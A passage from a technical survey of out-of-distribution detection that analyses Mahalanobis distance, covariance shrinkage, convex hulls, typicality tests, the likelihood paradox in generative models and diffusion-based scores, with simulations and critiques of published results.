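Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, measured the inflation by simulation. They drew n training and n test points from a standard Gaussian, fitted a Gaussian to the training points and compared the two sets' distances from it. With n = 5,000, the test points lay farther from the fitted Gaussian as the dimension grew. For this n, the formula above gives a ratio of average squared test distance to average squared training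 distance of 1.02 at d = 100, 1.25 at 1,000, 1.67 at 2,000 and 5 at 4,000.

The minimum covariance determinant, an estimator designed to resist outliers, widened the gap between training and test points. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that it is unsuitable for high-dimensional data, even with more than five training points per dimension.

For d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, they estimate that a detector can recognise OOD inputs only beyond a distance of about 62 from the fitted Gaussian. With 20,000 training points, this threshold falls to about 50. Both thresholds are about 3.6 standard deviations above the average distance of fresh ID data.

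They then added OOD data with a shift of 8 and measured the separation between OOD and ID test distances with Welch's t-statistic, the difference between two group means divided by its standard error. As the training set grew from 5,000 to 50,000 points, this statistic rose from 39 to 154, while the statistic comparing test and training points fell from 708 to 204. They take this as evidence that a larger training sample stabilises the model and improves separability.

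Most of the rise in the t-statistic from 39 to 154 comes from the larger test set. The second experiment also had ten times as many test points, which by itself multiplies a t-statistic by √10, or about 3.2. Assuming groups of n points each, dividing the statistic by √n and applying Φ gives an approximate AUROC of 0.71 for n = 5,000 and 0.75 for n = 50,000, as in the table above. So the extra training data helped only a little, and even at n = 5,000 the detector was weak but well above chance.

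A shift of 32 was easy to detect at the same sample size. The number of shifted coordinates (one, half or all) made no difference, as expected for the Mahalanobis distance.

In another experiment, 1,000 of the ID features had pairwise correlations of 0.5, while the OOD features remained uncorrelated. At n = 20,000, the statistic rose from 95 to 1,278. Very little of this increase comes from the shift. The correlation reduces the ID variance to 0.5 in most directions among those features, while the OOD variance there is 1, so the squared distances of OOD data roughly double even without any shift.

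### The local outlier factor

Maciejewski and colleagues also compare the Mahalanobis distance with the local outlier factor (LOF), which does not fit a covariance matrix. LOF asks whether an input is in a sparser place than its neighbours are. For a chosen number of neighbours k:

1. The reachability distance of x from a neighbour y is the distance between them, or the distance from y to its own k-th nearest neighbour if that is larger.
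2. The local reachability density of x is 1 divided by its average reachability distance from its k nearest neighbours.
3. The LOF of x is the average local reachability density of those neighbours divided by that of x.

If an input is 6 units from its neighbours, and they are 2 units from theirs, its LOF is about 3. In a sparse cluster where every point is about 6 units from its neighbours, each point's LOF is about 1. LOF therefore adjusts for differences in density between clusters, which a single threshold on k-NN distance cannot do.

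In the comparison of the Mahalanobis distance with LOF, the ID data formed two Gaussian clusters and the OOD data formed a third, shifted by 8 from the nearer one. At 2,000 dimensions with 1,000 training points per class, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, while LOF had more than 80%. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis distance came closer to LOF, whose results were the same for both sample sizes.

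The 50% is expected, because the Mahalanobis detector estimated one covariance matrix for both classes from 2,000 points in 2,000 dimensions. Subtracting the two class means leaves the points varying in at most 1,998 directions, so the matrix has no ordinary inverse. Here n = d, so the factor √(1 − d/n) is zero.

The result for LOF is harder to explain. Each cluster is a standard Gaussian, so, averaged over training sets, LOF on the nearer cluster should detect a shift equally well in any direction. No score with this property can beat the exact density score, which reaches an AUROC of only 0.76. The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. The text places the ID means at 0 and −1 in every coordinate, which makes them √2,000 ≈ 44.7 apart, but the figure caption gives a distance of 1. Neither distance explains an AUROC above 0.8, so the actual experiment may have differed from both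 descriptions.

Even apart from this, the simulation favours LOF. Every feature has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, so ordinary Euclidean distance is already the right one. LOF uses that distance by default, while the Mahalanobis detector has to estimate two million variances and covariances. If the features had very different scales or strong correlations, Euclidean distance would make LOF perform worse, and estimating the covariance could be worthwhile.

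### Results on image features from 2022

The same paper tests these scores on features from two image classifiers, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. Both networks are old designs, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The table gives AUROCs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and the noise images are random pixels.

| ID data | OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal covariance | Shared covariance | Covariance per class | LOF |
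|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.988 | 0.946 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |

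Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, but they find the inflation in real features. With a separate covariance matrix for each CIFAR-10 class, the t-statistic for the gap between training and test distances averaged 40, compared with about 9 for the other distances in the Mahalanobis family. Euclidean distance uses no covariance matrix, so its t-statistic of about 9 suggests that the network itself places training images closer to their class means than it places test images.

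But estimation error does not explain the ranking of the methods. For CIFAR-10, the shared matrix uses 50,000 images for 2,048 features, so √(1 − d/n) is 0.98. A matrix for one class uses 5,000 images, so the factor is 0.77. Yet with CIFAR-100 as OOD data, the shared matrix does worse, at 0.782 against 0.859. Assuming that all classes have the same covariance, or rescaling the features at all, seems to matter more here than the number of images.

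### Better covariance estimates and their assumptions

Each of the usual remedies for a poor covariance estimate makes an assumption that leaves fewer quantities to estimate, and fails when that assumption is wrong.

*A shared matrix* pools the points from all classes after subtracting each class's mean. This is the standard form of the Mahalanobis score in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). With ten classes of equal size, the shared matrix has ten times as many points as a per-class matrix. But if two equally sized classes have variances of 1 and 9 in some direction, their shared estimate is 5. An input 4 units from the mean of the narrower class then counts as only 1.8 standard deviations away instead of 4, and the detector may accept it.

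A diagonal covariance matrix keeps the variance of each feature and sets all correlations to zero. With 2,000 features, this means estimating 2,000 numbers instead of about two million, and 5,000 points are enough to estimate each variance to within about 2%. However, the detector then misses inputs that break a correlation. If two sensors each have variance 1 and correlate at 0.9, a reading of +1 on one and −1 on the other has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5 with the full covariance matrix, but only 1.4 with the diagonal one. *Kernel Density Estimation* describes a way to make the same assumption without the Gaussian shape, by estimating a one-dimensional density for each feature and multiplying them.

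*Shrinkage* mixes the estimated matrix with a multiple of the identity:

S_shrunk = (1 − α)·S + α·v·I,

where v is the average variance of the features and α lies between 0 and 1. Any positive α makes the matrix invertible. Shrinkage raises the smallest estimated variances and lowers the largest, which corrects the main sampling error. However, it also raises variances that really are small. If a direction has a true variance of 0.01 and the average is 1, an α of 0.1 raises it to 0.109. A shift of 1 in that direction then counts as 3 standard deviations instead of 10.

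*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) applies shrinkage to detecting requests that fall outside a system's known categories. With five training examples per category, the uncorrected Mahalanobis distance did badly when its covariance was estimated from only 60 points. Sixty points vary in at most 59 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse when there are more than 59 features. The usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, gives zero weight to directions in which the points don't vary, so a shift confined to those directions doesn't change the score.

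One correction the paper considers is the Ledoit–Wolf estimator, which chooses α to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. This is a reasonable default, but it differs from choosing α for detection, because large variances dominate the squared error, while the Mahalanobis distance depends on the inverse of the matrix, where small variances dominate.

*COMBOOD* (2026) adds a constant C to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. At C = 0 the score is the standard Mahalanobis distance, and when C is large it ranks inputs almost as Euclidean distance does. For a single matrix, this gives the same ranking as shrinkage, because dividing the shrinkage formula by 1 − α gives S + C·I with C = α·v/(1 − α), and scaling the whole matrix does not change the ranking.

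*ReMaD* (2026) drops the directions with small variances instead of raising those variances. It keeps the principal components with the largest variances, up to a chosen share of the total variance, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance using only those. The stated reason is that the full distance would magnify low-variance features that are mostly noise. Dropping low-variance directions keeps very small estimated variances from inflating the distance, but the method cannot detect shifts in those directions.

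*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses a different error, which more data of the same kind would not remove. Unusual features in the training data can distort the covariance matrix. The method adjusts the matrix for each test input, using that input's features. It restricts the adjustment to the residual space, the directions outside the main principal components, on the grounds that the main components hold class information that the method should not shrink. It therefore tries to make better use of directions that *ReMaD* may discard. Which choice is better depends on the directions in which OOD inputs differ from ID data, and these cannot be determined from ID data alone.

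In the simulation with 2,000 dimensions, 5,000 points and a shift of 8, the best possible estimate of the covariance would raise AUROC from 0.71 to 0.76. Larger gains from these methods on real features probably come from changing how the score weights directions, not just from estimating the covariance more accurately.

### Nearly all fresh data lie outside the training data

A simpler idea is to skip estimating the density and call an input OOD if it lies outside the region the training data cover. One way to define this region is as the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

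In high dimension, the hull excludes almost all ID data as well. Suppose the training points and a fresh point x come from a standard Gaussian. Measured along the direction of x, the fresh point is at |x|, or about √d, while the training points follow N(0, 1). If no training point is farther out than |x|, a flat boundary separates x from all of them, and x is outside the hull. Averaged over x, a given training point lies farther out with probability at most 2^(−d/2−1). The probability that the hull contains x is therefore at most

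n · 2^(−d/2−1).

For a million training points in 100 dimensions, this is less than one in two billion. Even with a hundred trillion training points, more than 95% of new ID data would fall outside.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, define interpolation as making a prediction for a point inside the convex hull of the training data, and argue that it almost never happens in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions. They conclude that this distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is a poor guide to how well a model generalises. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already noted that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when training and test data have the same distribution.

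*Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that in image classification, all test images fall outside the hull of the training set, and that classification requires significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space. These findings are consistent with the bound, which for Gaussian data with 50,000 training points and d = 64 gives a fresh point at most a 6 in a million chance of falling inside the hull.

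Taken literally, "any dataset with more than 100 dimensions" is too broad. If 1,000 coordinates are all linear combinations of the same two Gaussian variables, the data lie in a plane, and the hull of 1,000 training points contains about 99% of new data. The hull contains most new data only if the data are spread through a flat space of few dimensions. Low intrinsic dimension alone is not enough, because points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but none of them is inside the hull of the others.

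A hull test can also accept points that are out of distribution. The average of the training points is always inside the hull. For photographs, this average is a blurred, greyish image, which the test would accept while rejecting nearly every real photograph. When there are more dimensions than training points, the hull lies in a flat subspace and has no volume, and *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls computing it "ultimately useless".

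*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) discusses enlarging the hull for optimisation with a model learned from data, where the search should stay in the region where the model is reliable. It cites Balestriero and colleagues as a reason why the plain hull may be too restrictive. For high-dimensional Gaussian data, the enlargement must be large. With a million training points in 100 dimensions, a typical new point is 10 units from the centre, and the hull reaches only about 5 units in that direction, so a margin of at least 5 is needed to include the point.

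Lazebnik (2024), in *Introducing 'Inside' Out of Distribution*, distinguishes OOD data surrounded by the training data from OOD data beyond it. An OOD value is inside for a given feature if the training data contain both a lower and a higher value of that feature, and outside otherwise. This definition does not use a convex hull. For example, suppose a model is trained on the heights of men in Bolivia and the Netherlands, where the averages are 163.0 and 183.8 centimetres. Men from most other countries fall in between, so they are "inside" OOD.

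This definition works better in higher dimensions. A fresh ID value falls outside the range of n training values with probability 2/(n + 1). With a million training points and 100 independent features, a fresh point has every feature in range 99.98% of the time, although it is almost certainly outside the hull. The ranges stop being useful only when d is comparable to n. With 5,000 training points and 10,000 independent features, a fresh ID point has about four features out of range on average.

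In simulations with up to 50 features, outside OOD data generally reduced a model's accuracy more than inside OOD data. The distinction therefore helps predict how badly a model will do, but it doesn't detect OOD data, because Lazebnik first uses a nearest-neighbour method to decide whether a value is OOD and only then checks whether it lies inside or outside the range.

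## When a correct density ranks the data wrongly

A detector that uses the exact ID density can still rank nearly every OOD point as more normal than nearly every ID point. This happens when the OOD data have the same centre as the ID data but a smaller spread, even if the two distributions overlap little.

### OOD data with a smaller spread

Let the ID data follow N(0, I) and the OOD data follow N(0, 0.81·I), so that each OOD coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. Both lie in thin shells around the origin, and the OOD shell has the smaller radius.

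| Dimension d | ID length (mean ± s.d.) | OOD length (mean ± s.d.) | Oracle AUROC | Density score AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 ± 0.7 | 2.8 ± 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 9.0 ± 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 20.0 ± 0.7 | 18.0 ± 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 ± 0.7 | 28.5 ± 0.6 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 |

The likelihood ratio is

p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x) = 0.9^(−d) · exp(−0.117·|x|²),

which falls as the length of x increases. The oracle therefore flags short points. The density score flags long ones, because the ID density is highest at the origin. The two rankings are exact opposites, so their AUROCs add up to 1.

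Each new coordinate adds a little evidence about whether a point is ID or OOD, so the two distributions overlap less as d grows. But the density score tends to rank OOD points above ID points. The average log density of OOD points exceeds that of ID points by 0.095·d, so at d = 1,000 a typical OOD point has about 10⁴¹ times the density of a typical ID point. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID data then accepts practically all of the OOD data.

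If the OOD standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the density score would rank points exactly as the oracle does, with an AUROC of 0.999 at d = 1,000.

### The typical set and the typicality test

Almost no ID data fall near the origin, so a detector could also flag points whose density is suspiciously high. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea. It uses the entropy H of the ID distribution, which is the average of −log p(x) over ID data. A batch of M points belongs to the typical set, with tolerance ε, if

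| (1/M) Σᵢ −log p(xᵢ) − H | ≤ ε.

For a single point and the standard Gaussian, this reduces to ½·| |x|² − d | ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √d. The density rule also accepts the whole ball inside that shell.

For a trained model, nobody can calculate H exactly, so the test works as follows:

1. Estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training data. Averaging over samples drawn from the model also works in principle, but detection was markedly worse.
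2. Draw many batches of size M, with replacement, from held-out ID data, and compute each batch's distance from H.
3. Set ε so that it covers a chosen share of these batches, such as 99%.
4. Flag a test batch if its distance from H exceeds ε.

The test corrects the ranking in the Gaussian example. For single inputs, its AUROC is 0.73 at d = 100, 0.96 at d = 400 and 0.999 at d = 1,000. At d = 1,000, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data also accepts about 0.3% of OOD data.

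The typicality test does worse than the oracle at d = 100 because it has to check for deviations on both sides of the shell. For the same reason, it does worse than the density score when the OOD data have larger norms than the in-distribution data. For a shift of 10 in 1,000 dimensions, with equal spread, the density score has an AUROC of 0.93 and the typicality test 0.88.

Testing inputs in batches helps if all the inputs in a batch come from the same source. In the Gaussian example, ten inputs of 100 dimensions give the same AUROC as one input of 1,000 dimensions. But in a batch that mixes unusually short points with unusually long ones, the deviations can cancel.

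The typicality test fails when the OOD data lie on the ID shell. Suppose each ID input is 100 sensor readings from a standard Gaussian, and a fault makes every negative reading positive. Each input keeps its length and therefore its density, so the density score and the typicality test both have an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Yet the two distributions barely overlap, because only about one ID input in 10³⁰ has no negative readings, and the oracle can separate them by checking for a minus sign.

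A less contrived case combines a shift with a smaller spread. If the OOD data follow N(m, 0.81·I) and the squared length of m is 0.19·d, the shift adds as much to the average squared length of the data as the smaller spread removes. At d = 1,000, where m has length 13.8, the typicality test has an AUROC of 0.49, while the oracle is almost perfect.

Nalisnick and colleagues state that, given enough inputs, their test detects any OOD distribution whose typical set does not lie inside the ID one. This is slightly too strong, because detection depends on whether the OOD average of −log p(x) differs from the ID average, H. The shifted Gaussian's typical set includes points far from the ID shell, in the direction of m, but its average equals H, so even an enormous batch looks normal.

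### The likelihood paradox in deep generative models

Something like the smaller-spread example has also turned up in real image models. A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data, and several kinds give a density, or a close approximation to one, for any input. People had long proposed rejecting inputs with low density.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested this on Glow, a normalizing flow they trained on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles. They report density in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of coordinates, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, and SVHN images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 coordinates, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, so on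 average a house-number image had roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a photograph like those in the training set.

The same thing happened with a Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, which gave clothing 2.958 bits and handwritten digits 1.833. Two other model families, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also showed the reversal, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference. The effect ran in only one direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

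Nalisnick and colleagues explain the reversal much as in the Gaussian example. They approximate the log density by a quadratic around the mean of the data and assume that both datasets have the same mean. For a Glow that changes volume by the same factor everywhere, the difference in average log density then depends on the difference in pixel variance, summed over the image. The summed variances for the three colour channels are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. They say that SVHN, with its lower variance, "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. SVHN's total is 82% of CIFAR-10's, close to the 81% in the Gaussian example.

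The approximation is crude, since some pixel means differ by almost 38 on a scale of 256. But it predicts that shrinking the variance of an image set, by moving every pixel closer to mid-grey, will raise the set's likelihood. In tests, this happened for both datasets.

### Rival explanations

Typicality was the explanation in the 2019 paper. It fits the observation that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns higher density to images of house numbers. A region can have very high density but so little volume that the model almost never produces a point there.

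However, this does not show that the model's density is correct. A house number could have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, as in the Gaussian example, or only under a flawed model of it. Either way, the samples would contain no house numbers.

Even when two datasets are easy to separate, a good density model doesn't necessarily rank the OOD data lower. The two Gaussians at d = 1,000 are as easy to separate as the image datasets tested by Just and Ghosal (2019), and the exact density still ranks them backwards. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal infer from the separability of the images that a good density model should rank OOD images lower, so they blame the models for the wrong rankings. They show that a small neural network can distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN with over 95% accuracy on each, using only 30 principal components, and that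 a flat boundary completely separates the clothing from the digits.

Their experiments are harder to dismiss. A single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix, fitted to CIFAR-10, gave CIFAR-10 test images an average log density of 5,060 and house numbers (SVHN) −199,300, with an AUROC of 1.0. For a Gaussian, a difference in log density corresponds to twice that difference in squared Mahalanobis distance. The average squared distance was therefore about 409,000 greater for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, where a typical image has a squared distance of roughly 3,000. So although SVHN has less total pixel variance, it extends far outside the range of CIFAR-10 in some directions, and a model that gives those directions enough weight will detect it. Whether those directions hold anything meaningful or only traces of image compression is a separate question.

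With Fashion-MNIST as ID data, better-fitting models were not better detectors:

| Model | Average log density, clothing | Average log density, digits | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-covariance Gaussian | 294 | −31 | 0.865 |
| Small autoregressive flow | 613 | −517 | 0.918 |
| Large autoregressive flow | 1,749 | 1,267 | 0.735 |
| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 1,943 | 0.5 |

The table shows that test likelihood is a bad guide to choosing a detector, because AUROC does not rise as likelihood improves down the table. This does not rule out model error, since the likelihood of ID test data measures fit only where ID data fall, and a model can improve there while getting worse everywhere else.

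Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, mention two further explanations. Serrà and co-authors point to image complexity, with models giving high density to simple images regardless of what they show. This fits the 2018 experiments, in which constant images had the highest likelihood of any inputs tested, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model. Kamkari and co-authors point to the geometry of the density, in particular regions where the data vary in few directions.

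Correcting for complexity can also make detection worse. *SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) reproduces results for the likelihood of a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.921. With the datasets swapped, it lowered the AUROC from 0.990 to 0.080. The correction seems to have replaced a bias towards accepting simple images with a bias towards accepting complex ones.

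### Density depends on the coordinates

There is a more basic objection to density scores, and it applies even to a perfect model. A change of coordinates can stretch some parts of the space more than others, and the density falls most where the stretching is greatest. If y = g(x) for an invertible function g, then in one dimension

p_Y(y) = p_X(x) / |g′(x)|.

Suppose the waiting time between two events follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, so its density is e^(−x). The density is 0.90 at a wait of 0.1 hours and 0.37 at a wait of one hour. If we record the logarithm of the waiting time instead, we divide the old density by the derivative of log x, which is 1/x, so the new density is x·e^(−x). This is 0.09 for the shorter wait and 0.37 for the longer one, so the shorter wait now has the lower density, even though the events are the same.

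Rescaling or rotating the data does not change how density ranks the points, but other invertible transformations can produce almost any ranking. Replacing x by its cumulative probability makes the ID density constant, so neither a density score nor a typicality test can distinguish any two points. Le Lan and Dinh therefore argued that even a perfect density model cannot guarantee that anomalies will be detected.

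A change of coordinates can also correct the density score's ranking. In the two-Gaussian example, replacing every point x with x/|x|² turns short vectors into long ones. The ID density in the new coordinates is p_X(x)·|x|^(2d), which increases with the original length |x| when |x|² is below 2d, as it is for almost every point at d = 1,000. OOD points now have the lower density, and the AUROC of the density score rises from 0.0004 to 0.9996.

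Changing coordinates does not affect the oracle, because the factor |g′(x)| divides both densities and cancels in the likelihood ratio. The total variation distance also stays the same, provided the change of coordinates loses no information, so we can describe the overlap between two distributions without specifying coordinates.

### When the density score is the best one

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) defend density scores by considering OOD data that are uniform over the space. In that case p_OOD(x) is a constant c and the likelihood ratio is c/p_ID(x), so ranking points by low ID density is the same as ranking them by likelihood ratio, which gives the best possible AUROC. Uniformity is sufficient but not necessary, since the density score also gives the best possible AUROC for the Gaussian with a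 standard deviation of 1.1, which is far from uniform.

The result also implies that a density score in any coordinates is the best detector of OOD data that are uniform in those coordinates. Uniform data in pixel space are images in which each pixel has a random colour, like static on an old television. Images of house numbers look nothing like static, so the result doesn't guarantee that a density score in pixel space will detect them well.

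Järve and colleagues suggest that some transformation can always make the OOD data uniform, and leave this for future work. This is true for OOD data with a density, because replacing each coordinate in turn with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones makes the data uniform. But finding this transformation requires knowing the OOD distribution, and someone who knew it could use the likelihood ratio directly.

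A more practical version of the idea is to use a trained classifier's features as coordinates, which may work better than pixels. Järve and colleagues tested this by training a diffusion model on the features of a ResNet-18 image classifier. The diffusion model also maps each feature vector invertibly to a point in a Gaussian "prior" space. This gives two scores, the density of the feature vector and the Gaussian density of the point it maps to, which are the same model's density in two sets of coordinates. The table gives AUROCs for OOD images that are similar to the ID data (near) or very different from it (far).

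| ID data | OOD data | Feature density | Density in prior space | Diagonal Gaussian | k-NN distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 0.873 | 0.894 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 0.917 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 0.762 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 0.794 | 0.781 | 0.672 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 0.522 | 0.591 | 0.709 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 0.638 | 0.711 | 0.772 | 0.932 |

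For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the feature density had an AUROC of 0.933, so the well-known reversal disappeared. This supports the claim that pixel space is part of the problem. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of pixel space, because the classifier learned its features from class labels, which a density model of pixels doesn't have.

On ImageNet-200, which has 200 classes, the feature density performed close to chance on near-OOD images and worse than a diagonal Gaussian. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly trained for so many classes. The simple k-NN distance did better in every row of the table.

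The two diffusion scores differ by up to seven percentage points, so the choice of coordinates also matters for real features. A related effect was found in Glow in 2018. Its density in the latent Gaussian space correctly ranked house-number images slightly below CIFAR-10 images, but the volume term in the change-of-variables formula reversed the order. The volume term can't be the only cause, because house numbers still received higher density in a version of Glow with a constant volume factor, where both densities rank images identically.

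### SCOPED: comparing slope with curvature

SCOPED measures typicality without computing a likelihood. It uses two properties of the log density at a point. One is the squared length of its gradient, and the other is its curvature, meaning minus the sum of its second derivatives over all coordinates. For data drawn from p, the two have the same average under mild conditions. SCOPED divides one by the other:

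T(x) = |∇log p(x)|² / (−Σᵢ ∂²log p(x)/∂xᵢ²).

For the standard Gaussian, the gradient is −x and the curvature is d, so T(x) = |x|²/d. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, ID points have T = 1 ± 0.045, while OOD points average 0.81. Since unusually low and unusually high values should both count as OOD, Barkley and colleagues estimate the distribution of T on ID data with a one-dimensional KDE and flag values that are rare under it. Because T is a single number, this avoids the sample-size problem of KDE in high dimension. But for a Gaussian, T depends only on the length of x, so SCOPED, like the typicality test, would miss OOD points with a typical length, including those produced by the fault that removes minus signs.

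A diffusion model provides the gradient directly, and random probes can estimate the curvature with little compute. SCOPED computes T for the image at two levels of added noise and keeps the more anomalous result. This takes the equivalent of about four passes through the network, compared with 1,000 for a diffusion likelihood.

In the image experiments, Barkley and colleagues train the diffusion model on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, whichever dataset is ID. Only the KDE uses the actual ID data. When CIFAR-10 is ID, T therefore compares photographs of frogs and trucks with a density of faces, and there is no reason to expect it to average 1. T may still be a useful statistic, but the argument from typicality no longer applies.

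AUROC averaged 0.892 over nine pairs of datasets. It was 0.814 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.477, slightly worse than chance, for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Picking the best noise level for each pair would have raised the CIFAR-100 result to 0.768, but that choice requires OOD data.

### Reconstruction error can be reversed too

Another common score uses reconstruction error instead of density. The detector adds noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and measures how far the result is from the original. The assumption is that a model trained on ID data will restore ID images more accurately than OOD images.

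The two Gaussians also violate this assumption. If we add standard Gaussian noise to a point x, the best denoiser for the ID data halves the noisy vector. Its squared error, averaged over the noise, is |x|²/4 + d/4. This error increases with the length of x, so reconstruction error ranks points exactly as the density score does, with an AUROC of 0.15 at d = 100 and 0.0004 at d = 1,000.

Javid and colleagues write the average OOD error minus the average ID error as the sum of two terms. The first is how much harder the OOD data are to denoise than the ID data when each has its own ideal denoiser. It is negative if the OOD data are easier. The second is the penalty for using the ID denoiser on OOD data, which is never negative. In the Gaussian example at d = 1,000, the first term is −52.5 and the second is +5.0, so the average error is 47.5 lower on OOD data than on ID data.

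They estimated both parts for SVHN using diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. SVHN images were easier to denoise, and the penalty offset only 18% to 51% of that advantage. This looks like the complexity explanation applied to reconstruction.

A second mechanism doesn't require ID and OOD data to differ in spread. Javid and colleagues simulated ID data in two or four Gaussian clusters, with OOD data at the midpoint between them, much as in Morteza and Li's simulation. When there is a lot of noise, the denoiser can't identify which cluster a point came from, so it predicts a position near the midpoint, and its error is much larger for ID points than for OOD points.

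With two clusters and OOD data half as spread out as the ID data, the average reconstruction error was in the right order at low noise and reversed at high noise. The midpoint is eight ID standard deviations from each cluster mean, so the exact ID density would separate these data almost perfectly. Here reconstruction error goes wrong and density does not. With four clusters and a fixed, fairly high noise level:

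- moving the clusters further apart restored the right order;
- letting each cluster vary in more directions lowered the AUROC of reconstruction error from about 0.61 to 0.30;
- compact OOD data gave a reversed order, and spreading them out corrected it.

All these simulations use 16 dimensions, so they don't show how the reversal changes with dimension. The same paper gives some indication with a simpler model, in which the ID data lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD data lie on a third sheet midway between them. The difference in average error depends only on the coordinate that separates the sheets. As with a fixed shift, extra coordinates along the sheets add only noise, so the AUROC moves towards 0.5, whether it started above or below. But with the smaller-spread Gaussian, every added coordinate strengthens the reversal.

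The proposed remedy is to measure the denoiser's uncertainty as well as its error. Near the midpoint, a noisy point could have come from any of the clusters, and the range of plausible originals is widest. A score based on this range kept an AUROC near 0.72 in the simulation where the AUROC of reconstruction error fell to 0.30. For real images, DUO estimates something similar by nudging the noisy image in 32 random directions and measuring how much the activations in an intermediate layer change. It then combines this score with the reconstruction error in a weighted sum, choosing the weights from ID data alone.

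DUO averaged an AUROC of 0.897 across twelve dataset pairs, compared with 0.838 for the best earlier method tested. It reached 0.986 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN but only 0.544 for CIFAR-100 against CelebA.

Such comparisons depend heavily on how researchers run the older methods. Javid and colleagues report an average of 0.756 for SCOPED over twelve pairs, including three harder ones that the SCOPED paper does not use. On the nine pairs the papers share, SCOPED averages 0.80 in their results and 0.892 in its own paper. Other methods vary even more. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the SCOPED paper lists an AUROC of 0.091 for diffusion likelihood and 0.390 for the reconstruction method DDPM-OOD, while the DUO paper lists 0.545 and 0.944. These gaps are several times larger than DUO's lead over its closest competitor.

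## Data that fill only part of the space

The number of recorded coordinates does not by itself make detection hard or easy. If ID data come from a standard Gaussian in ten dimensions and OOD data are shifted by 3, the density score has an AUROC of about 0.85. The table gives the AUROC of two scores when the data also include 990 coordinates unrelated to the shift. It uses the same normal approximation as before and assumes that the detector knows the exact covariance.

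| Appended coordinates | Ambient dimension | Euclidean length | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 990 constants | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 990 with noise of s.d. 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 990 with noise of s.d. 1 | 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A constant coordinate does not change the distance between any two points. For the Mahalanobis distance, the table assumes the pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions without variance. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 adds only 0.1 to the average squared length of about 10. But the Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction to unit variance, so this faint noise harms it as much as the loud noise in the last row does.

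### A small shift across thin directions

Euclidean length did better in the third row because the shift was in the ten wide directions. If the shift is in the thin directions, the order reverses.

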